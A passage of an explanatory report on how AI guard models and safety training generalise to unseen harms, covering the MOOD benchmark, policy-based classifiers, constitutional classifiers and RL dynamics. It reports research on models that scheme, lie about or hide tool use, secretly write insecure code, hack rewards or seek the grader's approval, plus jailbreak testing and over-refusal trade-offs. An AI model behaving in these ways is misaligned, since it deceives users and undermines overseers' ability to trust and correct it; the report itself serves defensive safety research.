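MOOD also includes 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which was absent from the guard model's training data. They are used to measure how often a monitor flags a conversation merely because it is unfamiliar. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. For "stated uncertainty", a language model with general instruction training rated how sure it was that a conversation was acceptable.

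| Monitor | Average recall on held-out kinds | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With perplexity and Mahalanobis | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The Mahalanobis combination flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili but only 1.8% of the insecure code. Stated uncertainty gave the best trade-off in this test, but it was less reliable elsewhere and slightly lowered recall for the smallest Qwen model.

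Suppose deployment data contains 4,000 harmful documents of kind C and 30,000 harmless ones in a new language, as in the earlier example. If the average recall figures applied to kind C, adding the Mahalanobis detector would catch about 270 more of the harmful documents and wrongly flag about 29,500 of the harmless ones. If a missed harm is again 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should still add the detector, even though nearly all the false alarms would affect speakers of one language.

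Feng and colleagues remedied this simply by adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector. The detector then flagged 7.6% of the Swahili test conversations, down from 98.4%, and the published average recall stayed at 44.8%.

Adding 20 examples of an unfamiliar language can be enough to stop it from standing out to the detector. Suppose a developer fits the detector to 40,000 safe conversations, and Swahili lies 200 standard deviations from their average in one direction. Adding 20 Swahili conversations multiplies the variance in that direction by about 21, which reduces the distance from 200 to about 44. Feng and colleagues give 50 to 100 as the typical range of distances.

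Harmful conversations in Swahili would no longer stand out either, so the developer would have to rely on the guard model to catch them. The benchmark includes only harmless Swahili conversations. Someone must also notice each unfamiliar use and confirm that the new examples are safe, so the remedy can't prevent the first false alarms after a launch in a new country.

These results cast doubt on T3's performance in other languages. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3, fitted to English, performed consistently across 14 languages, detecting harmful prompts with an AUC between 0.977 and 0.982. But they mention only harmful prompts in the other languages, and a detector that flagged everything in Japanese would do very well on such a test. T3 may raise fewer false alarms than MOOD's detectors, because it uses different representations and some embedding models place translations close together.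 Testing T3 on harmless prompts in each language would show whether it does.

### Training on more kinds of failure

Developers can also label more kinds of harm and hope that the guard model generalises better. To test this, Feng and colleagues first trained seven guard models, each on the original data plus one of the seven held-out kinds. For each kind, they counted the conversations flagged by at least one of the six models not trained on it, which they call the *union*. Then, for each kind, they trained a single guard model on the original data plus the other six kinds, which they call *all-but-one*.

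Both approaches benefit when two kinds of failure are similar. If all-but-one does better than the union, the improvement must come from learning about several kinds together. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Kind of failure | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
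| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Training on several kinds together clearly helped with hidden tool use and scheming, but it made little difference to most of the others and seems to have worsened results on jailbreaks. Scheming results improved at all six Gemma and Qwen model sizes. Other gains were less consistent. With the largest Qwen model, for example, recall on lying about tools was 27.8% for the union and 7.3% for all-but-one. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied training data alone.

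That conclusion is probably a little too pessimistic, because the comparison favours the union. Each of the union's six models can flag a different 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%, while the all-but-one model flags 1%. Some of the union's recall therefore comes from allowing more false alarms.

The all-but-one models averaged 51.8% on the seven kinds, compared with 31.3% for the original guard model and 39.2% for the original with both detectors. Labelling six more kinds of failure helped more than detecting unfamiliar inputs, though much of the benefit came from related kinds. Labelling hidden tool use alone, for example, raised recall on lying about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

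Some additions to the training data made detection worse, as the labelled shirts did in the clothing experiment. Training on insecure code lowered recall on scheming from 37.1% to 30.7%. No combination of other failures taught the guard models to recognise insecure code, and the best result in any of the six models was 10.2%.

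## Guard models that judge by a written policy

The guard models in the MOOD tests did not learn to recognise insecure code from any combination of labelled failures, but a developer can describe insecure code in a sentence. Some guard models work from such descriptions. The developer writes a *policy*, a document describing which content is harmful and which is acceptable, and a language model applies it. The policy can cover a kind of harm even if the developer has no examples of it.

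### Reading the policy at the time of use

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a policy and a piece of content as input, reason about whether the content breaks the policy, and return a verdict along with the reasoning. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to classify posts about cheating. The forum can write its own policy and revise it without retraining the model. A guard model trained only on labelled examples has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, so every change of policy requires retraining.

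OpenAI recommends the models for new or changing harms, and for developers with too few examples to train a good classifier. It uses a similar tool internally, called Safety Reasoner. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks. Safety reasoning takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some launches.

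In an internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives scores of 46.3% for the larger model, 32.5% for the general model OpenAI built it from, and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score 46.3%.

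OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer with that many examples of kinds A and B might therefore keep an ordinary classifier for those kinds and use a written policy for everything else. The reasoning that comes with a verdict can also misstate the policy, so it isn't fully reliable.

### Training on examples generated from a constitution

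Anthropic uses a written policy, which it calls a *constitution*, to generate training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system that blocks information about chemical weapons. Its constitution lists harmful subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as high-school chemistry. The method has three main steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests for each category, then writes harmful and harmless responses to them.
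2. Automated tools translate and reword this text and add known jailbreaks.
3. The developers train one classifier on the requests and another on the responses. The response classifier gives a new score after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

The researchers tested the classifiers on jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the training data. The share of attempts blocked rose from 14% to 95%. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

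*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest published version, which costs much less to run. A simple classifier checks the main model's internal activations during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which sees both the request and the response. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that it adds about 1% to computing costs. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious vulnerability but no *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on most questions in a subject. Attackers had found a universal jailbreak for the first version.

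These are strong results against new attacks, but the attacks all sought information that the constitution already covered. A question about nerve gas still belongs to a listed category when it is disguised in a new way. The tests don't measure how the classifiers would handle a kind of harm missing from the constitution.

### Gaps in a written policy

If the policy has no rule covering C, a guard model that follows it faithfully will let C through, and a more capable model may do so more consistently. A classifier trained on examples generated from the policy has the same gap.

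Writing a rule is much easier than collecting examples. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so a guard model could have checked replies against them without any labelled examples.

Even a written rule may have no effect if the training data doesn't cover it. The constitution behind *HaloGuard 1.0* divides 29 areas of harm into 380 categories and 2,416 subcategories, but according to the paper, these counts don't describe the data in the final release. If a developer sampled 5,000 examples from a constitution of this size, with each subcategory equally likely to be drawn, we would expect about 305 subcategories to have no examples.

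Screening can also keep a rule from being applied. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier to select relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. If the small classifier selects 30% of the documents of kind C, the system can catch at most 30% of them, however well the policy describes C.

Vague rules cause a different problem, which is inconsistent judgments. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a separate policy document for each category of harm. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long, and each rule is there to settle a borderline case that would otherwise have no clear answer. Suppose that, under a vague rule, a guard model flags a borderline document 60% of the time. Two independent runs will then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6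 × 0.4). If a clearer rule makes the model flag the document 98% of the time, two runs will disagree only about 4% of the time. But policy writers can write such rules only for the borderline cases they have thought of.

### Tests on unseen policies

Many guard models receive a list of harm categories with each request, so a developer should be able to replace the list with a new one. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, tested how well this works. They compared five guard models with their corresponding general instruction-following models on a familiar policy and a new one. The familiar policy came from a widely used list of hazards, and the new one covered eight risks in financial services, such as disclosing confidential information. The table shows F1 scores for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

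| Guard model | Familiar policy: guard | Familiar policy: general | Financial policy: guard | Financial policy: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

On the financial policy, four of the five guard models did worse than the corresponding general model. The four larger general models did about equally well on both tests, which suggests that the guard models' lower scores weren't due to the financial test being harder. Specialising in one policy probably made most of the guard models worse at applying another.

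The models missed violations most often when the risks were least like those in the familiar policy. Across the seven models analyzed in more detail, the average miss rate was 57% for violations of financial impartiality and 17% for those involving personal information.

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy, Augmented Policy Training, which changes the policy from one training example to the next so that a model can't succeed by memorising it. In some examples, one to five categories are deleted from the policy. In others, a language model adds or widens a rule so that a previously acceptable prompt breaks it. For instance, asking whether it would be fine to eat any animal becomes a violation once the policy includes a suitable rule on the treatment of animals.

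With this training, Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, scored 0.83 on the financial policy, up from 0.71 with ordinary safety training. It matched Granite Guardian 8B and beat the other four guard models. Duplicating the training examples without changing the policies gave only 0.67, so extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Deleting categories without widening any rules gave 0.77. Widening rules alone produced a model that caught every violation, but half of its flags were wrong, presumably because it had learned that almost any prompt breaks some rule.

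The method doesn't help every model. Gemma 2 2B scored 0.80 after the training, about the same as its 0.81 as a general model. On a medical test, Llama 3.2 1B had a recall of 0.99 after the training, compared with 0.95 for the general version, but the test contained no acceptable prompts, so it couldn't measure false alarms. For a model that is already good at applying policies, the main benefit may be avoiding the damage that ordinary safety training does.

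*GSPR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained guard models on a wider range of policies, 167 from 19 lists. It varied which categories appeared in the prompt and sometimes added one called "others". On four datasets with unseen policies, the best model correctly judged whether content was safe 93.1% of the time and identified the category 79.9% of the time. But Qwen3-8B, the general model it was trained from, already scored 92.7% and 76.5%. Training improved an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, much more, from 86.9% to 92.8% on safety and from 54.5% to 79.7% on categories.

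Recognising that a prompt was harmful was easier than choosing the right category of harm. On one of the four datasets, the version based on Qwen2.5 recognised 97% of the harmful prompts but categorised only 58% correctly.

### Results by category

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) found that gpt-oss-safeguard performed much worse. The study tested 14 guard models on 79,331 texts and gave the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model a written policy for each category. The table compares that model's recall with the average and with Qwen Guard's, which was the highest overall.

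| Category | Average of 14 models | Qwen Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 78% | 98% | 61% |
| Violence | 71% | 98% | 37% |
| Hate speech | 62% | 89% | 34% |
| Sexual content | 59% | 89% | 27% |
| Health misinformation | 57% | 82% | 22% |
| Harassment | 54% | 78% | 23% |
| Profanity | 51% | 76% | 9% |
| Threats | 43% | 73% | 11% |

gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 25% of the unsafe texts overall, perhaps partly because the labels and the policies defined harm differently. Most of the texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, and counted as unsafe if an automated toxicity score was above 0.5. A text with some swearing could score that high without breaking a reasonable policy. On ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, OpenAI reports an F1 score of 0.80 for the same model, compared with 0.38 here. But the toxicity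 scores can't fully explain the misses, because the model also caught only 36% of the harmful texts from BeaverTails, which human annotators had labelled.

### Noticing that no category fits

A guard model with an incomplete list of harm categories would be more useful if it could flag harmful content that the list doesn't cover. Yu and colleagues trained their guard model, ProGuard, to do this for text and images. During training, they randomly removed categories from the list in the prompt. They rewarded the model for detecting when the right category was missing and for suggesting a name close to that of the missing category.

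To test ProGuard, Yu and colleagues removed half of the categories at random and asked models whether each piece of unsafe content fitted any that remained. On seven test sets, the larger version of ProGuard had F1 scores between 0.57 and 0.68, compared with 0.15 to 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.32 to 0.57 for GPT-4o mini. Yu and colleagues observe that the latter two models tend to assign content to a listed category even when it doesn't fit.

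ProGuard's scores are less impressive than the comparison suggests. If the removed categories contain half of the test items, a model that always answers "none of these" has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. ProGuard beat that score on only one test set and roughly equalled it on another. The 0.67 baseline is approximate because half of the categories may not contain half of the items.

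ProGuard was also trained on examples of many of these harms. Three of the test sets used its own taxonomy, so the categories removed from the prompt were still in its training data. The results therefore show little about whether it would recognise an entirely new harm.

A guard model may still block content that it forces into the wrong category. If it mistakes a document of kind C for one of kind A, it blocks the document, but the developer doesn't find out that C exists.

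### One document under three policies

Suppose A is phishing, B is refund scams, and C is chatbot replies that encourage people to stop taking prescribed medicine. One reply of kind C congratulates a user on giving up heart medication and tells them to ignore their doctor. The table shows how a competent guard model would probably judge this reply under three policies.

| Policy | Verdict | What the developer learns |
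|---|---|---|
| Flag phishing and refund scams | Acceptable | Nothing |
| Flag anything likely to cause serious harm | Unsafe | The reply is harmful |
| Flag phishing, refund scams and any other serious harm | Unsafe, "other" | The reply is harmful and the list has no category for it |

The general principle catches this reply but may miss harm that the list would catch. For example, a refund scam that costs somebody five dollars may not count as serious harm. Adding an "other serious harm" entry to the list keeps the specific rules and puts unlisted harms in one place for people to review.

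The argument for such an entry is that language models have already learned a lot about harm from their training text. A model trained on text about heart disease can recognise that this reply is dangerous without a labelled example. The general models' good results on the financial policy support this argument only partly, because that policy defined each risk, whereas "other serious harm" leaves the model to decide what counts. A model could still miss subtler harm, such as mild flattery that encourages a bad decision.

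A broad entry is also likely to cause more false alarms. Suppose it catches 60% of the 4,000 kind C documents in the example corpus and wrongly flags 0.5% of the acceptable documents. It flags 2,400 harmful documents and 4,900 acceptable ones, so about a third of its flags are correct. If missing a harmful document is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the entry would be worthwhile even if it caught only 25 harmful documents. If missing one is only twice as bad, the entry does slightly more harm than good even though it catches 2,400.

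Qwen Guard's "controversial" label for borderline content provides some evidence of how large the trade-off can be. When Harsh and colleagues counted this label as unsafe, recall rose from 47% to 84%, but precision fell from 89% to 69%. Their figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 7% to 46%. This rate would probably be much lower in ordinary use, since 79% of the safe texts in this test had toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5, just below the cut-off.

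Broad entries also make verdicts less consistent. A guard model might treat advice to follow a crash diet as serious harm in one run and allow it in another, and users can't tell in advance what the policy forbids. A developer can reduce both problems by requiring the guard model to identify who would be hurt and how, and by listing what doesn't count as harm. Sharma and colleagues consider a list of permitted content essential for limiting over-refusals, even when a constitution covers only one subject.

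A broad entry probably works better in a policy that the guard model reads than in a constitution used to generate training examples, because a classifier trained on those examples might learn only the harms they happen to include.

A developer can also send documents flagged as "other" to human reviewers instead of blocking them automatically. In the example, a reviewer who read a random sample of 30 of the 7,300 flagged documents would find about ten of kind C, which should be enough to write a specific rule for that kind.

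## Whether safety training extends to harms it never showed

A developer can also train the assistant itself to handle harmful requests safely. In refusal training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with suitable responses, which makes it more likely to respond that way. In *reinforcement learning* (RL) from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The assistant then produces many responses, and training makes the kinds that the reward model scores highly more common. The reward model also learns from a limited set of examples, which can leave out whole categories of harm. If nobody compared flattering replies with honest ones, it may well give flattery a high score.

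### Three rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to refuse requests for phishing emails (kind A) and refund scams (kind B), and to answer ordinary requests. The assistant then does well on new requests like those in training. It could have learned any of these rules:

1. Refuse requests that contain certain words, such as "password" or "phishing".
2. Refuse requests about phishing or refund scams.
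3. Refuse requests that would help somebody cause harm.

The rules give different results for requests that differ from the training examples. The last row of the table shows a request of kind C, which encourages people to stop taking prescribed medicine.

| Request | Wording rule | Topic rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phishing email, in familiar words | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A phishing email, in unfamiliar words | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
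| Help with resetting one's own password | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| Advice on how to spot phishing | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |
| A message urging a relative to give up heart medication | Answer | Answer | Refuse |

Bayes' theorem shows why more examples like the first row don't help:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule).

All three rules fit the examples equally well, so the last factor is the same for each. If the odds of the three rules were 5 to 4 to 1 before training, they are still 5 to 4 to 1 after a million examples. Neural networks don't literally do this calculation, but for them too, something other than the examples has to determine which rule they learn.

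Better examples can eliminate some possibilities. Phishing requests in unfamiliar words and harmless questions about passwords would contradict the wording rule. The topic rule is harder to eliminate. If the developer adds examples of kind C, a rule that lists three topics fits just as well as the harm rule, and the same is true for every later addition. The developer can only make the list so long that the harm rule becomes a much simpler explanation.

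*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a well-known example of this ambiguity from RL. Researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. According to *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), researchers still lack a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines what it will do in new environments.

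### Why a few examples might be enough

The optimistic argument is that pretraining has already made the model likely to learn the harm rule. A language model learns to predict court reports, medical advice, novels and arguments about right and wrong, which would be hard to do well without representing what people consider harmful. Safety training then only has to connect this concept to the assistant's behaviour, which might take few examples.

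The *persona selection model* is a version of this argument. On this view, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them. In human writing, someone who refuses to help with phishing is usually a decent person who would also refuse to talk a relative out of taking heart medication.

Studies of what happens inside language models give the argument some support. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that several categories of harm share some of the internal features involved in refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) took a more direct approach. The researchers used requests from one category of harm to choose which of a model's parameters to remove, then tested the model on another category, excluding any requests that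 belonged to both. They conclude that the mechanism behind harmful responses is shared across types of harm.

The same paper separately measures whether a model produces harmful content, refuses a request, recognises it as harmful and can explain why. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it might correctly answer "yes" when asked whether a message is dangerous, but still write the message when asked to. So even if a model learns a good concept of harm in pretraining, safety training may not teach it to apply that concept to every kind of request.

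### Training on one category and testing on others

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals extend to categories of harm absent from safety training. They first trained Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, to be helpful without any regard for safety. More than 90% of its responses to harmful requests were then unsafe.

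Next they trained copies of this model on 1,000 examples each, half of which were ordinary helpful answers. The other half covered many categories of harm for the "broad" copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for the "narrow" copies. They removed every harassment example that also involved weapons and every illegal-acts example that also involved misinformation, so they could use weapons and misinformation as missing categories.

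All the narrow models became much safer, both on HarmBench as a whole and on the missing categories. The original model gave harmful responses to more than 90% of the requests, and the rate was about 56 percentage points lower for even the worst narrow model. But the narrow models were less safe than the broad ones, and the worst still gave harmful responses to more than a third of the requests.

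This is good evidence against a pure topic rule, which would have left the missing categories unchanged. It is weaker evidence for the harm rule, because HarmBench consists of harmful requests, and a model that had become wary of anything unusual would also score well. The 500 helpful examples in each training set should have limited such overcaution, but they were ordinary instructions, and detecting it would require borderline requests. HarmBench's requests are also mostly blunt, so it barely tests harm that looks like everyday conversation.

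In the MOOD tests, researchers trained guard models on six kinds of failure and tested them on a seventh. The models did well when the seventh was scheming but caught almost none of the failures when it was insecure code. An assistant's refusals may be similarly uneven.

### Broad effects of narrow training

Insecure code also provides the best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice. This didn't happen when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was just as insecure.

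In that comparison, the wording and topic of the answers stayed the same while their apparent purpose changed, so the models seem to have learned something about the intention behind the code. This supports the idea that different kinds of bad behaviour share a representation.

But the effect runs in the harmful direction, and it may not work as well in reverse. Secretly sabotaging a user's code is strong evidence of a malicious character, because few other characters would do it. Refusing to write a phishing email is weaker evidence of a good one, because a kind person would refuse, but so would a clerk who follows a list of forbidden topics and doesn't care about anything else.

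Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) later tested training for beneficial behavior in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations, each with criteria for a good response, to train 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. One model spent 5% of its RL training on these conversations and the rest on standard data, while a comparison model used the same amount of computing power on standard data alone.

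The model trained on the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and the model was significantly worse on 3. It lied less about its use of tools, although none of the extra training had rewarded good behaviour with tools.

In a stricter test, all the extra conversations were about health. The resulting model improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and *reward hacking* (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). A model whose extra data contained no health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations.

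These results are impressive, but the researchers held back domains rather than traits. A model that learns to be truthful about medicine and is then truthful about software has applied a trained trait to a new subject. Avoiding a category of harm that was missing from training may require a trait the model was never trained on. If the 15 traits had left out everything related to flattery, would the model still have become less sycophantic? Training on 14 traits and testing on the fifteenth would help answer this.

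Jagadeesh and colleagues also measured how closely scores on different alignment evaluations correlated across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation was only 0.107, although a single common factor explained 28% of the variation, more than chance would produce. If one general concept of harm controlled all of this behaviour, the correlations would probably be much higher. Errors in the evaluations would also lower the correlations, but good behaviour in language models seems to have many partly separate components.

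In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models and data they generated themselves. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, including improvements in domains they had left out of training. On two other models the effects were much weaker. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough to improve these models and that newer models had less room for improvement.

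### Where safety training doesn't carry over

Safety training can also fail to extend to other requests on a subject it covered. Addepalli, Yerram and Suggala (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, started with harmful questions that models refused, then asked the models natural-sounding questions close in meaning. Popular models, including GPT-4, gave unsafe answers to some of these, even though nobody had written them to get around safety training.

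A model that had fully learned the topic rule or the harm rule would have refused such questions, so wording must have influenced the models that answered them. Over-refusal, where models decline harmless questions that contain alarming words, is further evidence that wording matters. But the researchers were looking for failures, so finding some doesn't show that they are common. A model can also rely on wording in some cases and on a concept of harm in others.

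Safety training also covers some categories of harm better than others. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* tried 11 categories of harmful questions and kept only the 7 that its models refused more than 80% of the time. The models didn't consistently treat the other four as harmful.

Newer models are safer in the categories that developers measure. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was safer than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, in all four of the paper's broad categories: illicit activity, sexual content, hate and sensitive subjects. The improvement was especially large for questions about illicit activity that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. In a comparison of two versions of one model, the version trained to give safe answers was at least as safe in every category as the version trained to refuse.

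But those categories were part of the safety data, so the improvement doesn't show how GPT-5 would handle a category missing from that data. GPT-5's low scores on the mental health and emotional reliance tests that OpenAI added later are more relevant. Those tests include hard cases, but the scores still suggest that a strong general model can be weak on harms its developer has just begun to measure.

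### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Developers can try to make a model more likely to learn the harm rule by teaching it why a request is harmful. The simplest reason for refusing to write phishing emails might be that they trick people into acting against their own interests. That reason also applies to a message that persuades somebody to give up heart medication, whereas the instruction "refuse to write phishing emails" does not.

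*Deliberative alignment*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about the policy before answering. It works roughly like this:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A second model, which can also see the policy, selects the best results.
3. Developers train the assistant on these results without the policy in the prompt, so it has to learn the policy and recall it.
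4. RL then rewards answers that follow the policy, according to a grader that can read it.

A guard model that judges by a written policy receives the policy with each request, while an assistant trained this way has to remember it. Reasoning should help with unfamiliar wording, because the assistant can work out what a request is for before comparing it with the policy. It helps less when the policy is missing a category, because both the assistant and a guard model can follow an incomplete policy faithfully and still allow kind C.

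Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that reasons carry over. To produce each safety example, a language model criticised a harmful answer according to a short constitution and then rewrote it. The four constitutions were based on consequentialism (judging acts by their outcomes), deontology (following duties and rules), virtue ethics and the idea that AI should be subordinate to people. After training, the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics and deference to authority.

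Models trained on the consequentialist examples became more favourable to utilitarian statements and less favourable to rule-based ones. Deontological examples had the opposite effect. Both shifts occurred even in models whose safety examples all concerned harassment or illegal acts, so the training had taught them more than which topics to refuse. The results for the subordinate constitution were less clear, partly because one model hedged so much.

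The choice of constitution also affected how far safety extended. The virtue ethics model was the safest of the broad models on HarmBench, but the consequentialist model was the safest of those trained only on harassment. A developer who compares constitutions only on familiar categories could therefore choose one that does worse on new categories. All the safety examples came from a constitution, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasons work better than plain refusals.

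OpenAI's latest guidelines rely more on general values. In October 2026 the company reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update also removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

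*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec saying that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody fully anticipated. It also warns against a model that privately decides what people "really" want. The Spec therefore asks the model to point out consequences a user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to the user. For kind C, this might mean explaining the danger of stopping heart medication without pretending to know what the user would want on reflection.

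Mowshowitz's main criticism is that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is another instance of the three-rule problem, because an easy example fits every rule the model might have learned. An example teaches the most when those rules give different answers.

The Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and they don't fully live up to it yet. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reports that the company admits this and is exploring new training methods to help models absorb the principles. Until OpenAI tests those methods on harms left out of training, we won't know how much the five values help with such harms.

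### How varied training can favour the wrong rule

Training on more varied examples is the natural remedy for a model that has learned a narrow rule, but it favours any strategy that works across many situations. One such strategy is to avoid harm. Another is *reward-seeking*, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that. A reward-seeking model behaves just like one that avoids harm as long as the grader recognises every harm.

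Two recent papers describe mathematically how RL makes a trait more or less common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In a simplified form, suppose that a small training step changes the probability p(y) of each response y to

p(y) × (1 + η(r(y) − average reward)),

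where r(y) is the response's reward and η is the size of the step. The share of responses with some trait then changes by

η × Cov(trait, reward),

where the trait counts as 1 if a response has it and 0 if it doesn't, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if responses with the trait tend to get higher rewards.

For example, suppose 20% of an assistant's replies flatter the user, and these get an average reward of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the rest. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. With η at 1, one step raises the share of flattering replies from 20% to 21.6%. If the rewards stay the same, the share is above 80% after 30 steps. This can happen without anyone deliberately rewarding flattery, as long as flattering replies score slightly better on average. When Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on language models during RL, its estimates closely matched the changes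 they observed.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a related framework that separates the training pressures behind such changes. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts at tasks. A different habit earns a reward on each type of task, and the model nearly always uses that habit. Once in every 1,000 attempts, the model instead thinks about what the grader wants, which earns a reward on every type of task.

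| Types of task | Rewards for each task's own habit | Rewards for thinking about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| 1,000 | About 10 | About 10 |
| 10,000 | About 1 | About 10 |

With few types of task, training reinforces each habit far more than it reinforces thinking about the grader. With 10,000 types, it reinforces thinking about the grader more. If the model started out thinking about the grader ten times less often, this simple version would need ten times as many types of task to break even. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a more careful toy model, finds a similar trade-off, in which reward-seeking can start out rarer and still overtake the habits if the tasks are varied enough.

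The same arithmetic applies to genuine concern about harm, which also works across tasks and is probably much more common at the start because of pretraining. So varied tasks could still do more good than harm. But if the grader doesn't recognise kind C, an assistant that refuses such requests may lose reward for being unhelpful, while a reward-seeking one gets full reward for answering them. Varied tasks with an unreliable grader would then favour the reward-seeker.

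The evidence that RL does this is mixed. Højmark and colleagues taught versions of a model that its grader wanted one thing and that somebody else, such as its users, wanted another, then measured whose preferences the model followed. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did. Apollo Research also reports that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its grader shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the unmodified model. This result mainly shows that the test can detect reward-seeking, because the researchers had trained the model to do something close to it.

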